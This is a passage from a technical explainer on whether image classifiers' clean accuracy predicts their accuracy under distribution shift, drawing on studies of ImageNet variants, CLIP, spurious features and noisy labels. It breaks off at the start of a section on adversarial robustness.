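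These deviations are small, and someone choosing a model for ImageNetV2-like images could nearly ignore them. Deviations can be larger under shifts that change more about the picture. When models are scored by their worst answer across neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models average 6.7 points above the line on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust, though usually without beating ordinary models in absolute accuracy. On ImageNet-R, one model trained on extra data scored 29.1 points above the line.

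### Does the gap close as models improve?

A straight line with a positive slope shows that accuracy under the shift rises with clean accuracy. Whether the gap between the two accuracies also closes depends on how one measures it. The table uses the results of Recht and colleagues, and its last column divides the error on the new images by the error on the old ones. Fisher vectors and random features are methods that predate deep convolutional networks.

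| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy on new images (%) | Drop (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ImageNet* | | | | |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 | 1.2 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 1.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 1.5 |
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1.6 |
| *CIFAR-10* | | | | |
| Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 | 1.9 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 | 2.3 |
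| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 2.8 |

From AlexNet to PNASNet, clean accuracy on ImageNet rose by 26.4 points, but the drop in accuracy from the old test images to the new ones shrank by only 1.8. On CIFAR-10 the drop shrank much faster, from 12.5 points to 2.9, mostly because models were approaching 100% on both tests. On both datasets, the better models exceed their published error rates by a larger factor on the new images, even though they make far fewer mistakes in total. PyramidNet, for example, makes about one mistake in 62 on the old CIFAR-10 images and one in 22 on the new ones.

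Predictions for future models also depend on whether the line is fitted to percentages or logits. The percentage line predicts that a perfect ImageNet classifier would score 90.8% on ImageNetV2, while the logit line must reach 100% on both tests. The two lines differ by less than a point around PNASNet's accuracy, but for a model with 95% clean accuracy, the percentage line predicts 85.3% and the logit line predicts 90.3%. The results for weak models favour the logit line. For Fisher vectors, it predicts 25.8% and the percentage line predicts 18.8%, compared with a measured accuracy of 24.1%.

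The new images don't seem to be much harder for people. In a small experiment by Recht and colleagues, human accuracy on CIFAR-10 didn't fall significantly on the new images, and *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* cites a similar result for ImageNetV2. If so, the drop reflects a weakness of the models, and a better classifier could in principle close the gap.

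### Beyond ImageNet

Most of this evidence concerns ImageNet and related datasets. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) also found strong correlations between accuracy on the original and shifted data in a wider set of tasks. These covered variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images, photographs from wildlife cameras, and estimating the pose of computer-rendered household objects. The linear relationships held across architectures, training settings, amounts of training data and lengths of training. The results therefore extend to partly trained networks, whereas published models are usually fully trained.

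Miller and colleagues also reported weaker correlations under some shifts. These included some CIFAR-10-C corruptions and the change of hospital between training and test images in Camelyon17, a dataset for detecting tumours in microscope slides of tissue. So a strong correlation isn't guaranteed even when the classes stay the same.

The broadest test so far makes the exceptions look more common. Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, took nine architectures already trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on other tasks. They varied the learning rate, the length of training, the augmentation and the number of examples, which gave them more than 31,000 networks. From 36 datasets they formed 172 pairs, each consisting of a dataset used for fine-tuning and another dataset with the same classes. Plots of clean against shifted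 accuracy showed four patterns:

- **A rising line.** Networks trained on clip art and tested on sketches followed the familiar trend.
- **A vertical line.** Networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs had nearly the same clean accuracy, usually close to 100%, but very different accuracy on the photographs.
- **A flat line near zero.** Networks trained on infographics failed on quick line drawings, however accurate they were on infographics.
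- **A cloud.** For animals photographed by wildlife cameras at two different locations, clean accuracy revealed almost nothing about accuracy at the other location.

Wenzel and colleagues rejected a ceiling effect, in which the clean test is too easy to separate good networks from bad ones, as the explanation for the vertical pattern. If some networks were simply better, they argue, the same ones should rank highest in every pair of datasets, but the order looked largely random. The argument isn't conclusive, since a network could be better suited to photographs and worse suited to drawings. Whether or not there is a ceiling effect, clean accuracy doesn't help in choosing between two networks that both score 99%.

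They never saw a falling line, however. On average over all the tasks, clean accuracy was also the best single predictor of shifted accuracy among the measures taken on the original data. Averaging over tasks hides most of the exceptions:

| Architecture | Clean error (%) | Error under shift (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 10.1 | 36.4 |
| Swin | 11.1 | 37.1 |
| ViT-B | 12.4 | 38.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 12.4 | 40.6 |
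| EfficientNetV2 | 12.9 | 40.7 |
| DenseNet-169 | 14.5 | 44.3 |

These six architectures rank in almost the same order in both columns. But ViT-B and ResNet-50 have equal clean error and differ by 2.2 points under shift, and errors under shift are around three times the clean errors for all six. On the *ImageNet* shifts, the same networks' accuracy had an almost perfectly linear relationship with their accuracy on ImageNet itself. This suggests that the strong linear fit is partly due to ImageNet and its variants, and that a user with medical slides or wildlife photographs shouldn't assume an r² of 0.95.

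Clean accuracy is an even less reliable predictor when the classes change. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) measured how networks trained on CIFAR-10 performed on CIFAR-100, which has different classes. Clean accuracy correlated only weakly and inconsistently with performance on CIFAR-100, and networks with similar clean accuracy could differ drastically. This result limits the scope of the earlier linear trends but doesn't contradict them, since they all concern new images of familiar classes.

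### Corrupted images

How well clean accuracy predicts accuracy on corrupted images depends mainly on whether the pool contains models trained to withstand corruptions. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* averages accuracy over 38 corruption types and fits a trend line to the standard models. Several models with robustness techniques lie far above that line, which rarely happens on ImageNetV2. This is probably because developers can train directly against noise or blur, but nobody knows which alterations would imitate a newly collected set of photographs. Clean accuracy would not predict an improvement as large as DeepAugment's on noise and blur.

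Clean accuracy predicts accuracy on corrupted images well when training methods vary less. Wenzel and colleagues applied 17 corruptions at five severities to the test images of each of their tasks, then ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain many correlated scores. One factor accounted for most of the variation in clean error, corruption error and error under attack, but performance on natural shifts needed an additional factor. Clean accuracy therefore tracked corruption accuracy more closely than accuracy on real shifted data in this pool. Some of the networks had been fine-tuned with AugMix, which helps against corruptions, but most of the differences among the networks came from architecture and fine-tuning settings.

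Larger networks often do better on altered images, but within one family of vision transformers, DeiT3, size gave no benefit beyond its effect on clean accuracy. Dünkel and colleagues tested these models on generated images of snow, fog and other changes, and the bigger models lost less accuracy. They then computed the partial correlation between size and shifted accuracy, which removes from both whatever clean accuracy explains linearly. It was −0.36, so larger models may even have done slightly worse than their clean accuracy alone would predict. Because a single family contains few models, the negative sign deserves less weight than the absence of a positive correlation.

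### When the candidates are close together

A high correlation that depends on including weak networks like AlexNet does little to help a developer choose among models whose clean accuracies differ by only a point or two.

The largest study of this situation is Ho, Vo and colleagues (2025), *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and learns how the patches relate. Ho and colleagues trained three "supernets" once each and extracted 1,000 smaller transformers from each by varying the number of layers, their width and other design choices. They tested all 3,000 on eight altered or shifted versions of ImageNet and measured Kendall's tau between clean and shifted performance. Tau was highest for ImageNet-P, where the images change only slightly. It was relatively low for the other seven, which include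 ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch. They also divided the architectures from one supernet into 30 size bands, and the architecture with the best clean accuracy in each band was generally not the best under shift.

The clean accuracies in this benchmark are close together. They span 1.06 points among the transformers from the smallest supernet, 2.25 among those from the middle one and 0.56 among those from the largest. If two transformers differ on 5% of the 50,000 clean test images, with one right and the other wrong, chance alone gives the measured gap between them a standard error of about 0.1 points. That is large when 1,000 models are within 0.56 points of each other. Part of the low tau must therefore be noise, and the benchmark can't show that clean accuracy is a poor predictor for models whose clean accuracies differ by five or ten points. The shifted accuracies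 vary far more, spanning 8 to 10 points within each supernet on ImageNet-D, a set of difficult computer-generated images. The range on corrupted images also widens as the corruption gets more severe. Someone running an architecture search would miss these differences by looking only at clean accuracy.

*Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in a pool that varied in training method instead of design. It tested 12 ResNet-50 networks, each pretrained on images without labels by a different self-supervised method and then given a final layer trained with labels. Clean accuracies ranged from 66.5% to 75.1%. The correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy on the shifted images was 0.99 for ImageNetV2, but only about 0.6 for ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A. The correlation was also 0.99 for ReaL, but ReaL is a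 corrected set of labels for the original test images, so that result is little evidence about shifts.

| Method | Clean (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 75.1 | 61.4 | 18.9 | 19.2 |
| SwAV | 75.0 | 61.3 | 18.7 | 19.3 |
| MoCo | 74.4 | 61.1 | 24.4 | 26.1 |
| BYOL | 73.1 | 59.7 | 20.6 | 21.4 |
| SimCLR | 67.5 | 52.8 | 15.1 | 15.2 |

MoCo scores 0.7 points lower than DINO on clean images but 5.5 points higher on renditions. Among the seven methods with clean accuracies above 72%, the rank correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy on ImageNet-R is about −0.3, compared with about 0.75 for ImageNetV2.

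With only 12 models, a correlation of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.87, so the exact figure means little. The ImageNet-A result is even less informative, because all 12 networks are ResNet-50s and therefore score only between 1.1% and 3.3% there. But a 5.5-point difference on 30,000 renditions is much too large to be sampling error. Clean accuracy can be used to rank even fairly similar models under mild shifts like ImageNetV2. It can also separate good models from poor ones when the style of the images changes, but the good model with the highest clean accuracy may well not be the most accurate on those images.

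### Why are the lines straight?

The definition of accuracy does not require the points to fall on a line. Two models could each classify 80% of the clean images correctly but get different images right, and either could do better on a new test set. Researchers have proposed several explanations for the line, and each assumes that models resemble one another in some way.

Recht and colleagues offered a simple one, which they present as an illustration and not as the true cause. Give every image a difficulty τ and every model a skill s, and let the probability of a correct answer be Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If difficulty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ² across a test set, the model's accuracy on it is

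accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Applying Φ⁻¹, the probit scale, leaves (s − μ)/√(σ² + 1), which is linear in s. Since a model's skill is the same on both test sets, one can eliminate s and get

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u · Φ⁻¹(clean accuracy) + v

with u = √(σ₁² + 1)/√(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₂² + 1), where 1 stands for the clean test set and 2 for the new one. If the new images are harder on average, v is negative and the line moves down. If their difficulty varies more, the slope falls below 1.

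If both test sets have variance 1 and the new images are harder by 0.5, models with skills of 0.25, 1 and 1.35 have clean accuracies of 57%, 76% and 83% and new accuracies of 43%, 64% and 73%. These are close to the real ImageNetV2 results for AlexNet, ResNet-50 and PNASNet. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any smooth curve with one or two free parameters could pass near three such points.

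The crucial assumption is that the same images are hard for all models. A network trained on many drawings would violate it, because sketches that are hard for other models would be easy for that network. No single number for skill could then describe its performance on both photographs and sketches, and the network would lie above the line.

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why Do Classifier Accuracies Show Linear Trends under Distribution Shift?*, explain the trend without a scale of difficulty. They assume that two models agree more often than their accuracies alone would imply, and show that a roughly linear trend must then follow unless the shift is large. Agreement matters because it makes the models' ranking harder to reverse, as an example with invented numbers shows. Model A gets 70% of the clean images right and model B gets 80%. If their mistakes were independent, only A would be right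 on 14% of the images and only B on 24%. A shift could put A ahead by making the images that only A gets right about 1.7 times as common relative to those that only B gets right. If the models make similar mistakes, only A might be right on 3% and only B on 13%, and the relative increase would have to be more than fourfold.

There is some evidence for such similarity. Recht and colleagues noticed that convolutional networks shared many of their errors on CIFAR-10. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that whenever accuracy on shifted images is linearly related to clean accuracy, the rate at which pairs of networks agree on shifted images is also linearly related to their agreement rate on clean images. The argument is weak when a model was trained on very different data and makes different mistakes, or when the shift is so large that images that were rare in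 the clean test set make up most of the shifted one.

Miller and colleagues instead start from the data. In a simple version of their model there are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and the features x of an image follow a normal distribution with mean yμ and covariance Σ. A linear classifier with weights θ answers with the sign of θ·x. Its accuracy is

accuracy = Φ(θ·μ / √(θᵀΣθ))

If the shift multiplies the mean by α and the covariance by γ², the numerator is multiplied by α and the denominator by γ, whatever the weights are. Every linear classifier's accuracy on the probit scale is therefore multiplied by α/γ, so all linear classifiers lie on one line.

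This works only if the shift scales the whole covariance by a single factor. Suppose two features have μ = (1, 1) and independent noise of variance 1 in each. Classifiers with weights (2, 1) and (1, 2) both have a clean accuracy of 91%. If the shift doubles the standard deviation of the noise in both features, both classifiers fall to 75%. If it triples the standard deviation in the first feature only, the classifier with weights (2, 1) falls to 69% and the other to 80%. Clean accuracy can't predict this difference because it doesn't show which feature a classifier relies on more.

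Miller and colleagues tested this prediction on CIFAR-10 by adding two kinds of Gaussian noise to the images. Clean accuracy and accuracy on the noisy images fell closer to a line when the noise had the same covariance as the images than when it was equally strong in every direction. This may partly explain why some corruptions fit the trend badly, since many add a pattern that ordinary photographs lack.

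Real networks are not linear and real images are not Gaussian, although *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data* (2025) shows that the matching lines for agreement also appear in this simple setting. The line in the two-class version above also always maps an accuracy of 50% to 50%, whereas the ImageNetV2 line maps 50% to about 38%. The two-class version can therefore explain why the points fall on a line, but not why that line is so far below the line of equal accuracy. Recht and colleagues' difficulty model allows this downward shift, but it assumes that the same images are hard for every model.

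## When does the link between clean and shifted accuracy break?

Clean and shifted accuracy follow a straight trend line when roughly the same images are hard for different models and the features that help on the original images also help on the shifted ones. If either condition fails, clean accuracy may not predict shifted accuracy, or models with higher clean accuracy may consistently do worse on shifted images.

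### Test sets built from one model's mistakes

The trend line for ImageNet-A bends at the clean accuracy of ResNet-50, the network whose mistakes make up the test set, and then rises at least eight points for each point of clean accuracy. This selection alone can produce the bend. If all models agreed on which photographs are hard, and ResNet-50 got the easiest 90% of a large pool right, the filtered test set would be the hardest 10%. A model that got 85% of the pool right would get none of these photographs right, one with 91% would get a tenth of them, and one with 95% would get half. The slope would be zero up to 90% and 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 after that.

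If another model were also right on 90% of the pool but made mistakes independently of ResNet-50, it would get 90% of the filtered photographs right. Real models share some of ResNet-50's mistakes, so a low score on ImageNet-A partly shows that a model resembles ResNet-50. Keeping only the photographs that one model gets wrong therefore doesn't necessarily produce a harder shift. A gain of four or five points in clean accuracy can also account for a rise from 5% to 40% on ImageNet-A, so such a rise isn't necessarily a large gain in robustness.

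### Models trained on different data

CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the web instead of ImageNet's labelled photographs. To classify a picture, it compares the picture with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and picks the best match. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, compared their best CLIP model with a ResNet-101 that had the same accuracy on ImageNet:

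| Test set | ResNet-101 (%) | CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 70.1 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.1 |

The ImageNetV2 trend line predicts 64.2% accuracy for a model with 76.2% clean accuracy. The ResNet-101 is almost exactly on the line, and CLIP is about six points above it. On the other four shifts, the two models' accuracies differ by 35 to 74 points.

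CLIP differs from ordinary classifiers in the amount and kind of training data, the use of text and the loss function. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested these differences separately as explanations for CLIP's robustness. In one comparison, they restored the original Flickr captions to ImageNet photographs and trained image-text models on them. The captions gave these models little or no more robustness than ordinary classifiers. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's more diverse training images were the main cause of its robustness.

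Some less direct evidence also fits this. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, a much larger training set alone didn't always make a model more robust. Hesse and colleagues found image-text models fairly robust to changes of style, but they used the robustness ratio, not effective robustness. Image-text models also tend to have much larger training sets, so it is hard to separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

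There is a problem with the comparison itself, however. ImageNet's test images resemble the ResNet-101's training images but not CLIP's. For CLIP, ImageNet is already a shifted test set, and its accuracy there isn't clean accuracy in the strict sense. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* therefore predicts shifted accuracy from several test sets at once, which together cover the training data of all the models. With two test sets, the trend line becomes a plane:

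logit(shifted accuracy) = w₁ · logit(ImageNet accuracy) + w₂ · logit(web accuracy) + b

Take w₁ = w₂ = 0.5, b = −0.5 and two invented models that lie exactly on this plane:

| Trained on | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Web accuracy (%) | Shifted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76 | 45 | 49 |
| Web images | 60 | 70 | 53 |

The web-trained model looks remarkably robust if judged by ImageNet accuracy alone, because it is 16 points less accurate than the other model on ImageNet but four points more accurate under the shift. Neither model is unusual when judged by both test sets. The measured advantage of real image-text models shrank in the same way. Their accuracy on sketches hasn't changed, so they are still the better choice for sketches. But a developer shouldn't expect the same training method to produce the advantage on a narrower set of images.

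In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2025), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues found that a significant part of CLIP's performance comes from training images in the same style as the test images. They trained CLIP models on two sets drawn from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. One set contained only natural photographs, and the other only renditions, such as drawings and paintings. An earlier study from the same group, *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), removed only the training images most similar to the test images, and CLIP's accuracy stayed high overall. Training on many drawings therefore seems to matter more than training on near-copies of the test drawings.

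Altering the training images can have a similar effect. On ImageNet-R, a model trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, without additional photographs, scored 11.2 points above the trend line in the 204-model testbed.

### Features that mislead

Clean accuracy can also rise because a model has learned a spurious feature, a cue that predicts the label in one dataset but may not do so elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes an example from chest X-rays. In one dataset, images of collapsed lungs often showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A network that relies on the tube can do well on test images from the same dataset and still miss collapsed lungs in patients who have not yet been treated.

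A small calculation shows how a spurious feature can turn the trend line around. There are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and two features, each with independent normal noise of variance 1. The stable feature has mean y on both test sets. The misleading feature has mean y on the clean images but −0.5y on the shifted ones, so it points the wrong way there. If a linear classifier gives the stable feature a weight of 1 and the misleading one a weight of w, then

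clean accuracy = Φ((1 + w) / √(1 + w²))

shifted accuracy = Φ((1 − 0.5w) / √(1 + w²))

| w | Clean accuracy (%) | Shifted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| 0.25 | 88.7 | 80.2 |
| 0.5 | 91.0 | 74.9 |
| 1 | 92.1 | 63.8 |

Training for clean accuracy pushes w towards 1, since no other weight does better on the clean images. Gaining the last eight points of clean accuracy lowers accuracy under the shift by 20 points. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for linear regression. If a misleading feature's relation to the target changes enough under the shift, adding that feature to a model lowers its error on the original data but raises it on the shifted data.

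Their main experiment tested for this trade-off in Camelyon17, the tumour dataset in which the test slides come from a different hospital. They took ten DenseNet-121 networks that differed only in their random starting point, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer ten times for up to ten passes through the data. Saving it after every pass gave 1,000 classifiers. For a second group, they trained 24 last layers at once, with a penalty whenever two of them responded to the same features. This pushed some of the layers away from the features that ordinarily trained layers rely on, and gave about 24,000 more classifiers.

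Among the ordinary classifiers that shared a starting network, longer training usually raised clean accuracy slightly and lowered accuracy on the other hospital's slides. The differences in clean accuracy were so small that the pattern is hard to see without enlarging the plots. The pattern was much clearer in the second group, whose clean accuracies ranged more widely. In that group, as clean accuracy rose, accuracy on the other hospital's slides rose, peaked, and then fell.

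Wenzel and colleagues found no case among 172 pairs of datasets in which shifted accuracy fell as clean accuracy rose. Teney and colleagues attribute this to the choice of models. To test the explanation, they discarded most of their own models, keeping only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes, and plotted the results from all ten starting networks together. The falling pattern disappeared, leaving a vertical line like those Wenzel and colleagues had reported.

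The linear example can also show how the trade-off can be hidden in a pool of models. Suppose the classifiers give a weight of n to a third feature that is pure noise, which adds n² under both square roots. If w stays at 0.5, so that all the classifiers rely on the misleading feature, reducing n from 2 to 1 to 0 raises clean accuracy from 74.4% to 84.1% to 91.0% and shifted accuracy from 62.8% to 69.1% to 74.9%. A pool that ranges from badly trained to well trained models may therefore show a strong positive correlation, even though its best models would do better under the shift if they ignored the misleading feature.

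Throwing out models with lower clean accuracy hides the trade-off even more. Teney and colleagues criticise a benchmark called Spawrious, whose developers tuned every method for clean accuracy, got 98–99% each time, and reported no correlation with shifted accuracy. A correlation would have been very hard to detect across such a narrow range.

Teney and colleagues also found inverse correlations in four of five further datasets, this time with well-known training methods. One is waterbirds, an artificial dataset whose test images reverse the usual link between two kinds of bird and two kinds of background. Models are usually scored on their accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, so a model that relies on the background can score badly even if its average accuracy is good. Another dataset consists of paper abstracts split by date. The trade-off isn't limited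 to a single medical dataset, but most of the clearest image evidence comes from deliberately diversified last layers or from a dataset designed to mislead models. Nobody had applied the diversification method to whole deep networks, because it would have taken too much computation. It is still unclear how often the trade-off matters among the models people actually choose from.

### Noisy labels

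Wrong labels in the training set can also reverse the trend. A network that fits every training label has to memorise the wrong ones through irrelevant details, because the features that identify the class predict the right label. This may barely lower accuracy on new images of the same kind, where the details vary at random and their effects partly cancel out, but a shift can change many of them in the same direction and lower accuracy more.

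Suppose a linear classifier gives an image a score of 1, where any positive score is correct. The classifier also gives a weight of 0.1 to each of m irrelevant features, and the shift lowers each feature by 1 on average, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1. The probability that the score turns negative is

Φ((0.1m − 1) / (0.1√m))

which is 1% for m = 5, 50% for m = 10 and 99% for m = 20. Images of the other class, with negative scores, become safer under the same shift. With two equally common classes, accuracy would therefore fall towards 50%, not towards zero.

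Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, proved a more general version. It doesn't need normal noise and guarantees an error probability of at least 1 − e^(−Γ), with

Γ = m(τγ − C/m)² / (2σ²M²)

Here τ and M are the smallest and largest sizes of the irrelevant weights, γ is how far the shift pushes against them on average, σ measures the spread of the shift, and C is the highest score any image gets. For the example with m = 20, the guarantee is 92%. The theorem requires noticeable weights on irrelevant features, a shift that pushes against those weights, and scores low enough for the push to overturn. Fully fitting noisy labels tends to create the first condition.

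More training data can lower shifted accuracy when some labels are wrong. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, a model has about 20 exceptions to memorise in 200 training images and about 30 in 300. Sanyal and colleagues simulated data with one useful feature and 299 irrelevant ones. When some labels were wrong, larger training sets raised clean accuracy but lowered shifted accuracy, whereas both improved when the labels were correct.

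They found the same reversal in two image datasets. One was coloured MNIST, in which a network must tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9 and the digit's colour is a partly reliable hint. The shifted test images had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and class. Clean and shifted accuracy rose together when 0% or 15% of the training labels were wrong, but moved in opposite directions at 20% and 25%.

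The other dataset contained satellite images in which certain objects were more common in certain regions. The researchers trained more than 400 networks and, for some of them, added label noise with a probability of 0.5. The correlation was negative among networks that had fitted all the noisy labels. It was positive among networks trained on correct labels, and more weakly positive among networks trained with label noise that had not fitted all the noisy labels.

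Label noise of 50% is far more than a carefully labelled dataset should contain, so the satellite result shows that the reversal can happen but is little evidence of how often it does. The 20% at which coloured MNIST reverses is more plausible for labels collected automatically from the web. ImageNet also contains wrong labels, yet its trend lines rise, which suggests that modest noise isn't enough to cause a reversal under mild shifts.

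Sanyal and colleagues also conclude that misleading features without label noise were not enough to reverse the trend in their datasets, but Teney and colleagues found reversals without adding noise. The type of shift may explain the difference, since the misleading link is reversed on waterbirds but only weakened on coloured MNIST.

### Can a benchmark with a strong trend detect misleading features?

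That distinction is also central to a dispute about benchmarks. Researchers have developed many training methods to stop networks from relying on spurious features, but ordinary training often gets the highest shifted accuracy on the benchmarks used to test them. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most of these benchmarks are unsuited to testing such methods, because their shifts don't make the spurious features harmful.

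In the two-feature example, suppose the misleading feature's mean falls from y to 0.5y under the shift, instead of to −0.5y. The classifier with w = 1 then gets 85.6% of the shifted images right, and the one that ignores the misleading feature gets 84.1%. A method that removed reliance on the feature would therefore look like a failure on this benchmark, although it would be 20 points more accurate than the w = 1 classifier if the mean fell to −0.5y. Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift does reveal reliance on such features, and show that the strong positive trend between clean and shifted accuracy disappears when these conditions hold. In their audit, most leading datasets still had the trend.

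These benchmarks contain real shifts, such as new hospitals, cameras and regions, so there is an obvious case against discarding them. If models with higher clean accuracy also do better on these shifts, that is useful knowledge about the world, not a defect of the benchmarks. Discarding every benchmark where the two accuracies rise together would also make that pattern look rare.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer a partial answer in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They searched standard benchmarks for groups of images on which the trend reverses. Their method, OODSelect, gives each shifted image a weight between 0 and 1, then adjusts the weights step by step to minimize the correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy on the selected images. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset and measured the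 final correlation on models not used in the selection.

| Dataset | Shifted images | Largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 |
| VLCS (objects from four photo collections) | 2,656 | 800 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 6,122 | 1,500 |
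| PACS (objects in four artistic styles) | 3,929 | 250 |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all images but −0.60 over the 55,000 selected ones, which made up 77% of the total. Most of the images can show the opposite trend to the full set if the models' accuracies differ much more on the remaining images. For example, if model A beats model B by 75% to 72% on 77% of the images, and B beats A by 70% to 40% on the rest, B is ahead overall by 71.5% to 67.0%.

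Difficulty alone does not explain the subsets that OODSelect chose. The correlation was close to zero on the images that models misclassified most often, and strongly positive on random subsets. The wildlife images that OODSelect chose included partly hidden animals and infrared pictures, while those it left out looked more like the training images, with a centred animal in daylight. Among the X-rays, a group of diagnoses affecting the lining of the lungs was somewhat more common in the selected images (68% against 61%).

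These subsets can't show how common negative correlations are, because OODSelect looks for them, much as the makers of ImageNet-A looked for one network's failures. Measuring the final correlation on separate models rules out a coincidence among the models used for selection, but doesn't prove that a spurious feature is responsible. In PACS, the search found only a tiny subset.

The reply is right about average performance. A hospital whose patients resemble the full test set should choose the model that does best on it. But a strong positive trend can't show that a model doesn't rely on misleading features, and a hospital that mostly sees patients like those in the selected subset could end up with the wrong model if it chose the same way. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest building future benchmarks around natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which change the link between a feature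 and a label without anyone selecting images by how models score on them.

### Warning signs

A practitioner can often find out before deployment whether the trend is likely to hold, starting with the training data. If one candidate was trained only on photographs and another was also trained on drawings, their clean accuracies are a poor guide to which will be better on drawings. If the labels came from an automatic process, checking a few hundred by hand gives an estimate of the noise. A network that fits 100% of its training labels when a fifth of them are wrong has memorised the errors, and comparing it with a version saved earlier in training would show whether memorising them does harm.

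Developers can check for misleading features by identifying cues that accompany the label without causing it, such as a treatment device, a background or a brand of scanner. They can then test the model on images where the cue and the label disagree. A large drop in accuracy on those images means the model relies on the cue, so its clean accuracy will be misleading wherever the cue becomes rare or its link to the label reverses. Splitting the results by hospital, camera or lighting can reveal the same problem when nobody has guessed the cue.

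If accuracy on a small shifted sample peaks during training and then falls while clean accuracy keeps rising, the version with the highest clean accuracy is a worse model for the shifted images than an earlier one.

Some algorithms try to predict accuracy on unlabeled images, for example from how confident a model is or how often two models agree. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that most of them rank models well on synthetic corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts. They also failed on datasets with strong spurious correlations, where a warning would be most valuable. The failure disappeared when *ODP-Bench* tested each of the seven PACS categories separately to remove those correlations, and five of the algorithms then had average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. *ODP-Bench* therefore points to spurious correlations as a key cause of the failures.

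Labelling some images from the setting where the model will be used is more reliable. If exactly one of two models is right on 10% of the images, the difference in their accuracy on a sample of 500 has a standard error of about 1.4 points. That is too imprecise to rank two nearly equal models, but it would usually reveal a reversal of five points or more.

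## Are more accurate models harder to attack?

In 2018, Su and colleagues compared 18 ImageNet classifiers, all of them normally trained, meaning that no adversarial examples went into their training. Clean accuracies ran from 41.5% for a tiny MobileNet to 82.7% for NASNet. For each model they took the same 1,000 test images, dropped the ones it already got wrong, and searched for the smallest change that would make it give a randomly chosen wrong label. (Forcing one particular label is harder than causing any mistake at all, so an attacker who only wants an error could get by with less.) They concluded that the field had paid for accuracy with robustness, and they put the price in a formula:

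distortion = [2.9 · ln(1 − clean accuracy) + 6.2] × 0.01

Distortion here means the largest change to any pixel, as a fraction of the brightness range. The formula gives 0.038 for AlexNet, which has a clean accuracy of 56.9%, and 0.011 for NASNet. If the formula is right, fooling NASNet takes less than a third of the change needed to fool AlexNet.

### A line through six models

The formula's line runs through only six of the 18 models: AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-v2-152, Inception-ResNet-v2 and NASNet. These six make up the accuracy-robustness frontier, meaning that no other model in the pool beats any of them on both scores. A frontier has to slope downward, because a model that was both less accurate and less robust than another would not be on it.

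Seven invented models show how misleading this can be:

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Smallest fooling distortion (% of brightness range) | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57 | 1.0 | no |
| B | 63 | 1.4 | no |
| C | 68 | 1.6 | no |
| D | 72 | 3.0 | yes |
| E | 75 | 1.9 | no |
| F | 78 | 2.6 | yes |
| G | 81 | 2.2 | yes |

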